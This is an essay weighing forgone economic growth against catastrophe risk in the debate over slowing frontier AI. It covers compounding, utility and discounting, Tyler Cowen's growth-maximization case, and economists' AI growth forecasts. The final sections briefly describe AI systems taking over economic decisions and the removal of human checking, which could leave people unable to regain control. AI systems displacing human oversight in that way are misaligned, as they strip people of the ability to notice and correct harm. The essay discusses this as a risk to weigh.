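# Forgone Economic Growth as an Argument Against Slowing AI

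## What the argument claims and the concepts needed to test it

Forgone economic growth is the output and consumption that a policy prevents. One argument against slowing AI is based on this loss. Advanced AI may make economies grow much faster than they ever have, and growth compounds, so even a short delay could leave later generations much poorer than they would otherwise have been. People who make this argument can accept that AI is dangerous and still claim that the prosperity lost to a slowdown would outweigh the reduction in danger. They use growth economics to estimate the loss and moral philosophy to judge how much it matters. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, makes a moral case for maximizing sustainable growth.

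Here, a frontier slowdown means a deliberate delay in developing the most capable general AI systems. Existing systems stay in use, and so does narrow AI, which performs particular tasks but does not match humans across most cognitive work.

Whether to slow AI became a practical question in 2026. On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as MLex reported in *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. In September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, went further. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "an extra year or two" before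 models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend). President Trump has mostly resisted such calls. On November 9 Reuters reported a softer tone in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), but ten days later he told a summit of Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. By then the Democrats had won the midterm elections, which made safety legislation more likely, and on November 30 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both published more detailed proposals for limits.

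Some people oppose a slowdown for reasons other than forgone growth. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) traced the president's refusal to rivalry with China. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, came closer to the growth argument. He answered the November proposals by saying "Development is paramount" (quoted in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, The Free Press Journal).

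### The four steps

Written out, the argument has four premises.

1. Advanced AI would raise the rate of economic growth.
2. Growth compounds.
3. A slowdown would therefore cost future people a great deal.
4. This cost exceeds the value of the catastrophe risk that the slowdown would remove.

The conclusion is that governments and companies should not slow AI. It needs every one of the four.

Economists who expect AI to accelerate growth usually reason that new ideas have driven rising incomes for centuries, and that the number of able researchers limits how fast new ideas come. Software that does research would lift that limit. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in an interview for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, said that "you can just spin up a million instances" of a computer program. If this reasoning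 is wrong, or if existing and narrow AI would bring most of the acceleration anyway, slowing frontier AI would forgo little growth, and there would be little loss to compound.

Compounding means that each year's gain adds to the base for the next year's growth. An income of 100 that grows by 10% a year becomes 110 after one year and 121 after two, with the extra 1 coming from growth on the first year's gain. Over forty years, growth on earlier gains makes up most of the increase. Jones calculates that growth of 10% a year would multiply incomes more than fifty times in four decades (about 55 times if growth compounds continuously, 45 times if it compounds yearly). Real US output per person doubled over the past four decades. A slowdown that delays fast growth would cause a lasting loss, because the economy would stay the same percentage below where it would have been for as long as both paths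 grow at the same rate. If growth instead tailed off as incomes neared some ceiling, the delayed economy would catch up and the loss would end.

Premise 3 requires a judgement about wellbeing as well as arithmetic from the two premises before it. Consumption compounds, but harm to people is a loss of wellbeing, and how much wellbeing they lose from, say, a 15% cut in consumption depends on how rich they are. One can therefore accept that the forgone output is huge and still think the harm modest.

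The last premise compares the loss from slowing AI with the safety gained, and Amodei rejects it. He expects AI to "greatly accelerate economic growth rates" and writes that not building it would deprive humanity of benefits, but he still wants to slow down because he thinks the extra time would make AI much safer. Someone who believes that a slowdown removes no risk would oppose it because of any loss at all, without needing to consider how growth compounds. The growth argument has to work in the harder case, where a slowdown does make catastrophe less likely.

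The first and last premises are also linked. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) observed that AI seems most likely to threaten human survival in the same world where it brings profound gains in living standards. An advocate who raises the growth forecast by assuming more powerful systems therefore can't keep a risk estimate made for weaker ones.

### Never, later, and slower for good

Slowing AI can mean never building the technology, building it later, or accepting a permanently lower growth rate. These policies have vastly different economic costs. Suppose that consumption starts at 1 today and grows at a continuously compounded rate of 10% a year with advanced AI and 2% without it. The 2% rate is roughly the US record of the past 150 years. Jones chose the 10% rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

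| Policy | Consumption after 40 years | Share of the no-slowdown path after 40 years | Share after 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 54.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Two-year delay, then 10% growth | 46.5 | 85% | 85% |
| 9% growth for good instead of 10% | 36.6 | 67% | 45% |
| Never (2% growth throughout) | 2.2 | 4% | 0.2% |

The two-year delay lowers consumption by about 15%, which is a large loss, but the percentage doesn't grow over time. Equivalently, people reach every level of income 1.6 years later than they would have. Permanently losing one percentage point of growth does less damage at first, but the loss equals that of the two-year delay after sixteen years and keeps growing indefinitely. Anyone who objects to a year's delay by citing the effect of a lower growth rate over a century is therefore citing the loss from a different policy.

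The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the closest proposal to "never" in current politics. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, it would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill also includes a "later" provision, a pause on the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules. The bill has not left committee, and Sanders intends to bring it back in January, as TechRadar reported in *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Even the permanent ban would leave weaker systems legal. The bottom row of the table assumes that AI below the threshold adds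 nothing to growth, so it overstates what the ban would forgo at these growth rates.

Amodei's proposals belong under "later". In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and this time he gave durations. He urged Congress to bar developers from using their newest models to train successors for 60 to 90 days, and he said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, The Business Times reported in *Beyond our control*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable successors. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found 14 days absurdly short. For the sake of argument, he assumed six further generations of models once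 recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) takes off. On that assumption, the 14-day waits total 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days total 360 to 540 days. At the growth rates in the table, delaying the whole frontier by 84 days would reduce later consumption by a little under 2%, and delaying it by 540 days would reduce it by about 11%. Both figures are upper bounds, because other work continues during a wait and Anthropic's promise binds only Anthropic.

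A waiting period that applies to each new generation of AI and has no end date comes close to the third policy, because it slows progress for as long as the rule stands. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes a cap on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. The result is a delay if the cap rises quickly, but growth might also be lower forever if the cap always rises slowly. Nobody has shown how a ceiling on model capability would translate into a growth rate.

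### From lost consumption to lost wellbeing

Marginal utility is the extra wellbeing a person gets from one more unit of consumption. It falls as people get richer. In the models, a single number, γ (gamma), gives the percentage by which it falls when consumption rises by 1%. If γ is 1, an extra dollar does ten times as much good for someone who lives on $4,000 a year as for someone who lives on $40,000. If γ is 2, it does a hundred times as much.

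Economists usually build this into a CRRA utility function, short for constant relative risk aversion, in which γ is the same at every level of income. In Jones's notation, with c for consumption, utility is

u(c) = ū + ln c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), if γ is any other number.

With γ at 2, the second line becomes ū − 1/c. The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive compared with being dead, which Jones assigns a utility of zero. With γ at 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 units of utility, whether from 1 to 2 or from 64 to 128, so utility has no upper bound. With γ at 2, doubling consumption from 1 to 2 adds 0.5, the next doubling adds 0.25, and the one after that adds 0.125. All possible doublings starting from 1 add up to 1, so the first provides half of the possible gain. Utility can't rise above ū, however large consumption becomes.

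The two-year delay from the table shows how much the loss in utility depends on γ. After forty years, the delay leaves consumption at 46.5 times today's level instead of 54.6. Each person loses 0.16 units of utility per year if γ is 1, but only 0.003, about a fiftieth as much, if γ is 2. The two numbers are comparable because both utility functions set marginal utility to 1 at today's consumption. Premise 3 can therefore be strong or weak under the same growth forecast.

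In these models, γ measures aversion to risk as well as how little the rich gain from more consumption. People offered a coin toss that would either double or halve their consumption are indifferent if γ is 1. If γ is 2, they refuse, because halving their consumption would lose them twice as much utility as doubling it would gain. In Jones's results, how willing people are to gamble with survival depends heavily on γ.

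Pure time preference, written ρ (rho), is the rate at which wellbeing counts for less only because it comes later. At 1% a year, wellbeing a century from now gets 37% of the weight it would get today, and at 2% it gets 14%. This is separate from the fact that people a century from now may be rich and so gain little from another dollar. A positive ρ reduces the weight given both to the benefits of growth for later generations and to what those generations would lose if humanity died out. One unit of wellbeing a year forever is worth 100 units today at a ρ of 1%, and 50 at 2%. Whether a higher ρ strengthens or weakens the argument against slowing AI depends on when the benefits and the dangers arrive.

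### Weighing the loss against the risk

To compare a certain loss of growth with an uncertain disaster, the models use expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose that building advanced AI now carries a 10% chance of extinction, which has a utility of zero, and that survivors have a utility of 110. Expected utility is then 0.9 × 110 = 99. If a delay lowers the chance of extinction to 9% and survivors' utility to 109, expected utility rises to about 99.2, so the delay is worthwhile. If the same delay lowers survivors' utility to 108, expected utility falls to about 98.3, so the delay is a mistake. The break-even risk reduction is the fall in extinction probability that would exactly offset the utility survivors lose from a delay. When they lose one unit, it is about 0.8 percentage points. Premise 4 claims, in effect, that real slowdowns reduce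 the risk by less than the break-even amount.

The danger in that example was a one-time risk, which humanity faces only at the transition. Other models use an annual hazard, a chance of catastrophe that returns every year the technology runs. A one-time risk of 1% leaves a 99% chance of survival no matter how much time passes, but a hazard of 1% a year leaves a 67% chance after forty years, because the chance of surviving T years is e^(−0.01T). Jones uses a 1% annual hazard in his simplest model and says he made the figure up.

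The choice affects what a delay can achieve. Under a fixed hazard, starting two years late only removes two years of exposure by any given date. Over forty years, that raises the chance of survival from 67.0% to 68.4%, but the delay does not lower the hazard afterwards. In the November essay, Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, since the probability depends on how carefully developers build. If he is right, a delay helps through the work people do during it, and a model that holds the hazard constant leaves out the main benefit its users want to measure. But a delay in which nobody learns anything useful would leave a one-time risk unchanged, and the lost growth would bring no benefit.

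## Tyler Cowen's case for maximizing sustainable growth

In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), a short book of moral philosophy, the George Mason University economist Tyler Cowen argues that societies should maximize the rate of sustainable economic growth and that almost nothing except human rights should override this goal. Opponents of slowing AI can use the book to argue that lost growth seriously harms future people.

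### From disagreement to growth

Almost every policy helps some people and hurts others, and economists have no agreed method for weighing the gains against the losses. Cowen argues that the weighing is easy when the difference in wealth is large. He wrote in January 2019 in Cato Unbound, an online magazine that hosted a debate about the book, that life in a much wealthier society is better for virtually everyone. His examples are that Denmark today is a better place to live than Denmark in 1930, and that the United States is better than Albania. He thinks migrants' choices support this. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), he said he had in mind a standard of living perhaps three to five times higher.

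Cowen argues that if people with different values can all prefer the much richer society, they can also support the generations of high growth that lead to it. They may still disagree in the short term about whose preferences should count, but he thinks nearly everybody gains over a long enough period.

Cowen proposes a measure of wealth called "Wealth Plus", which adds leisure, unpaid work at home and environmental amenities to GDP. It appears in his 2017 online text, which the blogger mbkamdar summarizes in *Book notes*. Cowen compares a growing economy to the economist Frank Knight's Crusonia plant, an imaginary crop that keeps producing more of itself forever. He says a well-run modern economy comes close to this because people build on earlier ideas and seldom lose them.

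Cowen gives examples of how small differences in growth compound. If US growth had been one percentage point lower each year from 1870 to 1990, he says, Americans in 1990 would have had the living standard of Mexico. The slower economy falls about 1% further behind every year, and 1.01 to the power of 120 is 3.3, so Americans would have had about 30% of their actual income. Two extra percentage points of growth each year would make income three times what it would otherwise have been after 55.5 years, because 1.02 to the power of 55.5 is 3.

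Both examples change the growth rate for decades. At the growth rates used earlier, AI would have to arrive fifteen years late to put people as far behind as the slower-growing Americans. The 15% loss from a two-year delay is far smaller than the threefold gap at which Cowen expects nearly everyone to agree. In Econlib's *How important is economic growth and can we do much about it*, a reviewer guesses that roughly 99% of growth initiatives raise the level of GDP without raising its long-run growth rate. Cowen's reply to anyone who wants to make an exception for a small loss is that growth maximization should be treated as a rule, because each departure from it leaves people in the distant future far worse off.

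That loss matters only if future people count. Cowen favors a rate of pure time preference at or near zero, though he accepts discounting for risk and for financial flows. mbkamdar notes that at a 5% rate, one death today would count as much as 39 billion deaths in 500 years. Cowen also imagines astronauts who travel at close to the speed of light and return in the distant future, having barely aged. Nobody would take less care of them because they would return so late.

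In the Cato debate, Joshua Kim of Dartmouth College asked why he should support policies that make his grandchildren even richer when they will be much richer than he is anyway. Cowen's opening essay contains a partial answer. He concedes that past a certain level of comfort, a utilitarian has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth. But he thinks a pluralist, who also values discovery, beauty and tolerance for their own sake, has compelling reasons. Economists who use a utility function to measure the loss from a slowdown therefore capture only the utilitarian reasons, which Cowen calls modest.

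Cowen holds that rights limit what a government may do for growth. He says little about which rights he means, and his examples of violations are extreme, such as torturing babies. But even these rights aren't quite absolute for him. He thinks that if aliens were going to destroy the Earth unless someone murdered one baby, people would probably choose the murder and arguably should. So he would let preventing the certain end of the world override a right that growth never could. This ranks survival above growth, but it doesn't settle how to treat a small probability of extinction.

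### What "sustainable" does in the principle

Cowen doesn't automatically endorse a policy that raises growth but makes collapse more likely, because growth that ends in ruin is not sustainable. When Wiblin, then research director at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, asked him why he stressed faster growth over preventing a fall to zero, Cowen answered that his principle already covers both. He added that the two usually go together, since good institutions help both and a society that stays poor may be conquered or fail to cope with drought. Whether faster growth generally makes the world safer is an empirical question, and people who want to slow AI think that growth and safety conflict in this case.

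Cowen has no rule for such conflicts. Eli Dourado, another participant in Cato Unbound's debate, asked about an action with equal chances of tripling the world's wealth and destroying civilization, which has an expected value of 1.5 times present wealth. Cowen replied that he does not maximize "the expected value of civilization" and puts special weight on extinction. He would refuse to play double or nothing with the galaxy at odds of 51 to 49. He also said that the book offers no solution to the trade-off.

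His refusal is weak evidence of how large the special weight is. The bet he turned down has an expected gain of 2%, so even a slight extra aversion to extinction is enough to reject it. Someone deciding whether to accept a 1% risk of extinction to reach fast growth two years earlier needs a number for that weight. Cowen also told Dourado that his arguments apply best to outcomes within current growth trajectories, and growth of 10% a year with a chance of human extinction is well outside them.

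### Hanson, Callard and Wiblin

The economist Robin Hanson agrees with Cowen's main claims but finds the book evasive. In *Stubborn Attachments*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson (2018) complains that Cowen gives rights priority without listing them and defines Wealth Plus to include any good thing a reader might want. That broad definition makes it hard to object that growth would damage something valuable. It also makes the principle less useful to opponents of a slowdown, because someone who values human control over machines could count that control as part of Wealth Plus and favor slowing AI on Cowen's own terms.

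Hanson also objects to relying on a small chance that growth continues forever, arguing that policies designed for that unlikely case will almost certainly look like a huge mistake later. He asks which painful measures Cowen would accept for the sake of the future, and suggests some himself, including abolishing taxes on bequests, having presidents for life, and letting people sell themselves into slavery. Cowen answered on Twitter that he had already endorsed much of the list, though he thought the evidence was against presidents for life. He wouldn't go further because he wanted readers to stop "obsessing over particular policies". His reply answers Hanson's question about policies but doesn't address the objection about eternal growth.

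University of Chicago philosopher Agnes Callard thinks Cowen draws a commonplace conclusion from a radical premise. He gives everyone who will ever live an equal claim, then advises people to work hard, save and look after their families. She attributes this to the combination of zero discounting and ignorance of the distant future, since people who can't tell what would help their remote descendants may as well carry on roughly as before. In Cato Unbound's *The Radicalism of Stubborn Attachments* (2019), Cowen points to his proposal to spend much less on the elderly and much more on the young, which neither major American party supports. He later added that there is no reason to think current policy already maximizes sustainable growth.

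Her other objection concerns the value of a life. Cowen had suggested that a new life makes up for some of the value lost when another ends, at least in utility terms. In *When Economics Fails* (Cato Unbound, 2019), Callard answered that human beings, unlike houses, cannot replace one another. Cowen replied that if lives are not comparable at all, nobody can rank one state of society above another, and if they are, compounding growth decides the matter. Callard rejected this dilemma, arguing that people can decide how much they owe each person without comparing what those people are worth. For example, she comments on an outline from each of her students but won't read drafts, and she doesn't have to rank the students' minds to do so.

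Cowen's dilemma also skips a step when applied to AI. If lives are comparable, we can weigh the losses from a slowdown against those from extinction. People who live through a slowdown would lose some consumption, while extinction would kill everyone and prevent all later lives. The argument for growth succeeds only if the loss from slower growth is greater, which comparability alone doesn't establish.

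Wiblin agreed with most of Cowen's premises, including the zero discount rate, but drew a different practical conclusion. He argued that growth increases humanity's technological power faster than people improve their institutions and judgement. He added that plenty of people already have an incentive to make money, while few work on preventing a great-power war. Cowen said he would gladly see more work on nuclear risk but didn't know what most people could usefully do about it, whereas many can do something for growth. He also disputed the claim about institutions, arguing that most recent world growth came from better management and incentives in countries that were adopting existing technology.

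Cowen doubted that a society could make itself safer by giving up on growth. Even if it were proven that a world of contented hobbits would survive and ours would not, he thought people could reach the hobbit world only through brutal totalitarian rule, which might bring on the nuclear war they wanted to avoid. "We can't just slam the brakes on the car," he said. This is a strong objection to ending technological progress altogether, but he was not discussing a delay of a year or two in one technology, which requires much less coercion.

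### How the horizon decides the answer

A low discount rate gives more weight to survival as well as to growth. According to the Foresight Institute's seminar summary, *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen grants that existential risk far outweighs growth on extremely long time scales. He says his model suits people who expect a more modest future. He told Wiblin that even if everything ends in 10,000 years, higher growth now would bring very large benefits to billions of people. He doubted that humans would ever leave the galaxy, or perhaps even the solar system, because war keeps recurring and weapons keep getting more powerful.

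The time horizon can also be too short for Cowen's argument. He accepts that maximizing growth is the wrong guide if civilization is likely to collapse soon, because growth would have no time to compound. His case therefore needs a future long enough for growth to compound but short enough that extinction risk doesn't outweigh the gains.

Cowen thinks technology could make life about twice as good as it is now, but not a hundred times better. Suppose a year of life is worth 1 unit today and its value rises steadily to 2 units over fifty years, then stays there, with a constant population and no discounting. Delaying the start of that rise by two years replaces two years at 2 units with two years at 1 unit, so the total loss is 2 units multiplied by the population. That loss is the same however long humanity would last, while the loss from extinction at the start grows with every additional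 year humanity would have survived.

| Years humanity would otherwise last | Units lost to extinction | Units lost to a two-year delay | Approximate break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 175 | 2 | 1.1 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 1,975 | 2 | 0.1 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 19,975 | 2 | 0.01 percentage points |

On Cowen's horizon of 10,000 years, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about one in ten thousand. Even this modest horizon is long enough for survival to outweigh growth. Growth remains as important as survival only under different assumptions. If wellbeing rises without limit (γ is 1) and a policy permanently cuts growth from 2% to 1%, the share of total utility lost approaches one half as the horizon lengthens, so a longer future no longer favors safety. But 2% growth for a thousand years would multiply consumption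 485 million times, which Cowen doesn't expect.

Cowen could still argue that no available policy would reduce the risk by even one in ten thousand, or that a slowdown would increase it. Those claims are about what governments can achieve, and a low discount rate doesn't support them.

### Cowen on AI

In the 2018 interview, Cowen listed AI among the technologies that might bring the next spurt of "explosive growth", after which growth would slow again. He was more worried than pleased about the use of AI for surveillance. In March 2023 he addressed the risk of human extinction from AI in a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of such a major technology, so every detailed forecast, including doom, describes a remote possibility. He concluded that humanity should go ahead with AI. Critics replied that uncertainty about a technology's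 distant consequences does not rebut technical arguments about near-term ones. His agnosticism is also hard to reconcile with a confident growth forecast, which requires the same kind of foresight.

More recently, Cowen has asked people who fear AI for predictions they could invest in. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered in September that the investment advice he gets from such people is mostly bullish. They expect AI to become extremely powerful, so they buy chipmakers' shares. The chance of extinction affects the policies they recommend much more than their portfolios. Even a correct bet on extinction would be hard to profit from, so market prices are a poor measure of that risk. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, on Marginal Revolution, Cowen also posted without comment the abstract of a Nick Bostrom paper that defends accepting high risks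 to get superintelligence sooner.

In January 2025 Cowen told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his best guess was that AI would add half a percentage point to annual growth, because slow-moving people and institutions would hold back the rest. That forecast is low. Even Moll and Imas (2026), who reject talk of 10% growth within 10 to 15 years in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call total growth of 4–5% a reasonable baseline. If Cowen's half-point is right, a two-year delay would lower later consumption by only about 1%. Going without AI's contribution for forty years would lower it by 18%, roughly as much as a two-year delay would at Jones's 10% growth rate. A ban would therefore still do the kind of compounding damage that Cowen warns about, but a short delay would reduce consumption so little that his case against it has to depend on doubts about whether it would make anyone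 safer.

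## How much growth a slowdown would forgo

The consumption lost to a delay depends on how long the delay lasts and how much growth AI would have added each year. Forecasts of that added growth differ about 300-fold, so a one-year delay could reduce later generations' consumption by 0.1 percent or by 25 percent, depending on the forecast.

### A delay and a lower growth rate

Suppose that advanced AI would raise growth from h to g, and that a slowdown postpones the change by D years. Once the delay is over, consumption is lower than it would have been by this share:

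share lost = 1 − e^(−(g − h)D)

A one-year delay in moving from 2% to 10% growth would reduce later consumption by 1 − e^(−0.08), or 7.7%, whether measured after ten years or a hundred. The absolute loss would grow with the economy. Fifty years of 10% growth would multiply consumption by 148, and 7.7% of that is about eleven times what people consume today.

If a slowdown permanently lowers annual growth by x, the share of consumption lost after T years is 1 − e^(−xT). Growth that is half a percentage point lower reduces consumption by 5% after ten years, 22% after fifty and 39% after a hundred.

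When the numbers are small, the first formula implies that each year of delay lowers consumption by about one percent for every percentage point AI would add to growth.

### Catching up

The loss from a one-year delay stays at 7.7% only if growth stays at 10%. The delayed economy follows the same path a year behind an economy without the delay, so the gap between them depends on how fast the economy is growing at the time. If growth kept accelerating until it reached 30%, the delay would by then reduce consumption by 24%. If growth fell back to 2%, the gap would close.

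An economy that delays AI can catch up even if incomes never reach a limit. Suppose AI raises annual growth from 2% to 10% for twenty years, after which growth returns to 2%. An economy that starts a year late still gets twenty fast years, and from the end of year 21 it is on the same path as if it had started on time.

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that generative AI will raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. In this projection, growth returns to trend once firms have adopted the technology, apart from a lasting boost of 0.04 percentage points. On this forecast, a year's delay would lower output by roughly 0.15% during the first decade and 0.04% in the long run.

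A hard ceiling on consumption would also make the loss temporary. If consumption could never exceed fifty times today's level, an economy growing at 10% would reach that limit after 39.1 years, and one that started a year late would reach it after 39.9. People would lose a total of about 39 times today's annual consumption before then, but later generations would lose nothing. Even a permanently lower growth rate would only delay reaching the ceiling, to 41.2 years at 9.5% growth.

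Tasks that machines can never do could slow growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, suggest that examples might include running a kindergarten classroom or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Under their preferred parameters, output would rise about 3.6-fold if machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the other 5%, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

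In some other models, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Growiec and Prettner (2026) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that this is physically impossible. Growth would have to slow eventually, and an economy that had delayed AI would then close at least some of the gap.

### Forecasts from 0.1 to 30 points a year

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts that AI will add between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. It understates the gap between two estimates by calling Daron Acemoglu's 0.71% productivity gain and the 18% growth in Anton Korinek's scenarios a 25-fold difference. Acemoglu's number is a total for ten years and Korinek's is for a single year, so the annual rates differ more than 200-fold.

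Acemoglu (2025), an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, bases his low forecast on Hulten's theorem. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, he multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that in June 2026 Acemoglu still expected firms to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term. He estimated that productivity would rise by about 0.55% over a decade and GDP by 1% to 1.5%. The productivity estimate implies an average cost saving of 11% on the affected tasks.

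Estimates of how much AI would add to growth depend on how much time it saves and how often firms find it worth using. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's inputs with those in a January 2026 study by Anthropic. Both start from tasks that make up nearly a fifth of the wage bill. Acemoglu assumes that firms will use AI for about one in four of these tasks, and he takes his speed-ups from experiments in 2022 and 2023, in which people worked 1.2 to 1.6 times faster. Anthropic used conversations with its Claude models in late 2025 and found speed-ups of 9 to 12 times. It estimated a gain of 1.8 percentage points a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after adjustments. Anthropic's speed-ups probably overstate the average, because people bring Claude the tasks it does well. But Acemoglu's ten-year forecast is based on the models of 2022 and 2023, which comes close to assuming that AI stops improving, and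 his method leaves out any discoveries AI might make.

Jones and Tonetti reach a middle forecast by measuring how automation raised US growth in the past and extending the pattern. They treat output as the product of many tasks, and a parameter σ (the elasticity of substitution) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Below 1, every task is essential and the scarcest ones, the "weak links", limit total output. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks worth a share s of GDP, output would be multiplied by

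(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Suppose this happened to half of all paid work, which makes up about a third of GDP and is their stand-in for cognitive work. Output would rise by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3, the value they use. It would rise by half if σ is 0.5 and more than triple if σ is 0.75.

Growth still accelerates in their model, because automation produces new ideas, which bring more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical rate, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above trend. If all machines improved as fast as computers have, growth would approach 10% by 2040. Jones (2026) raised that 10% to 13% in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the slides for a talk in May. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a separate talk by Jones at Manifest, Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier and so puts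 growth in 2040 at 30% or more.

The historical measurements behind this forecast are unreliable. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". They estimate from its answers that machines in the private business sector have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points.

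Small errors in estimating the feedback between ideas and output also greatly affect projections of growth in the very long run. Jones and Tonetti summarize this feedback in a number, Φ. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at Φn / (1 − Φ), where n is population growth, which they set at 1% a year. Their historical estimate of Φ is 0.95, which gives 19% annual growth, although the economy would take a very long time to reach it. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%, and if Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating.

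The high forecasts assume that AI makes this feedback much stronger by doing research itself. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that make one another more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two loops together outweigh the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, the point where the model's output becomes infinite. Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it on its own.

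According to Growiec and Prettner, growth in a fully automated economy could rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20% to 30% a year, because once machines can do all the work, more machines mean more output. They assume that shortages of energy and other hardware will not hold growth back.

Most economists expect much less. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% annual US growth. The economists' median rose to 3.5% for a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. According to the same paper, that extra point would make the US economy 25% larger by 2050. The experts disagreed more about how highly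 capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so further progress in AI may not bring their forecasts closer.

Growth data may not settle the question soon either. AI Frontiers judged in May 2026 that the evidence so far favored the skeptics. But in Jones and Tonetti's historical scenario, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or never do.

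The next table applies the delay formula to these forecasts, with 2% growth as the baseline. It assumes that a one-year slowdown delays all of AI's contribution by a year, which overstates the loss if existing and narrow systems would still supply part of that contribution.

| Forecast | Economy | Points AI adds to annual growth | Consumption lost to a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, average over ten years | US | 0.1 | 0.1% |
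| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern, in 2075 | US | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Karger and colleagues, economists' "rapid" scenario | US | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Jones, all machines improve like computers, in 2040 | US | 11 | 10% |
| Growiec and Prettner, full automation | World | 18 to 28 | 16% to 24% |

### National output, world output and consumption

Most of these forecasts cover only the United States. AI Frontiers calculates its "quadrillion-dollar" gap by applying the forecast growth rates to US GDP, even where a forecast covered the world or a group of 47 countries. The total is a useful illustration, but it doesn't estimate what any actual slowdown would cost.

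The growth forgone depends partly on whether a slowdown is national or international. If only the United States slowed down, American firms could still adopt systems and ideas from abroad, so the country might lose less than a year's worth of AI growth. An international slowdown would affect every economy, though not equally. A delay at the frontier would not stop the catch-up growth that Cowen credits with most of the world's recent gains.

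Output is also larger than consumption, because part of it goes to investment and research. Jones and Tonetti keep investment and research at fixed shares of output, so consumption and output fall by the same percentage. Very fast growth would probably require far more investment in chips, power plants and robots. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, treats investment as a choice to consume less now in order to consume more later.

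If advanced AI led an economy to raise investment from 20% to 50% of output, consumption would immediately fall from 80% to 50%. With growth eight percentage points faster than before, consumption would take about six years to reach the level it would have had without AI. A one-year delay would therefore let people consume more at first and less later. The later loss is measured in goods and services, and its value to people who are already rich depends on diminishing marginal utility.

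### The same capabilities bring growth and danger

Forecasts of 20% to 30% growth assume machines that do every job better than people. Growiec and Prettner expect the same machines to take over the main decisions in the economy. Companies that kept slow human decision-makers would lose business to those that handed decisions to AI. People might then be unable to take back control if the AI's goals turned out to conflict with theirs.

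*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats human checking as the last bottleneck, one that would hold back growth even if it made up only 1% of the work and AI did the rest. Explosive growth would require removing this checking, which is one of the ways people could notice that something had gone wrong.

Suppose AI will either add 0.1 percentage points to growth and pose no extinction risk, or add 20 points and pose a 10% risk, and nobody knows which. A one-year delay would lower later consumption by 0.1% in the first case and 18% in the second, but only the second case has an extinction risk to reduce. An opponent of the delay who cites the 18% loss therefore has to accept the 10% risk as well.

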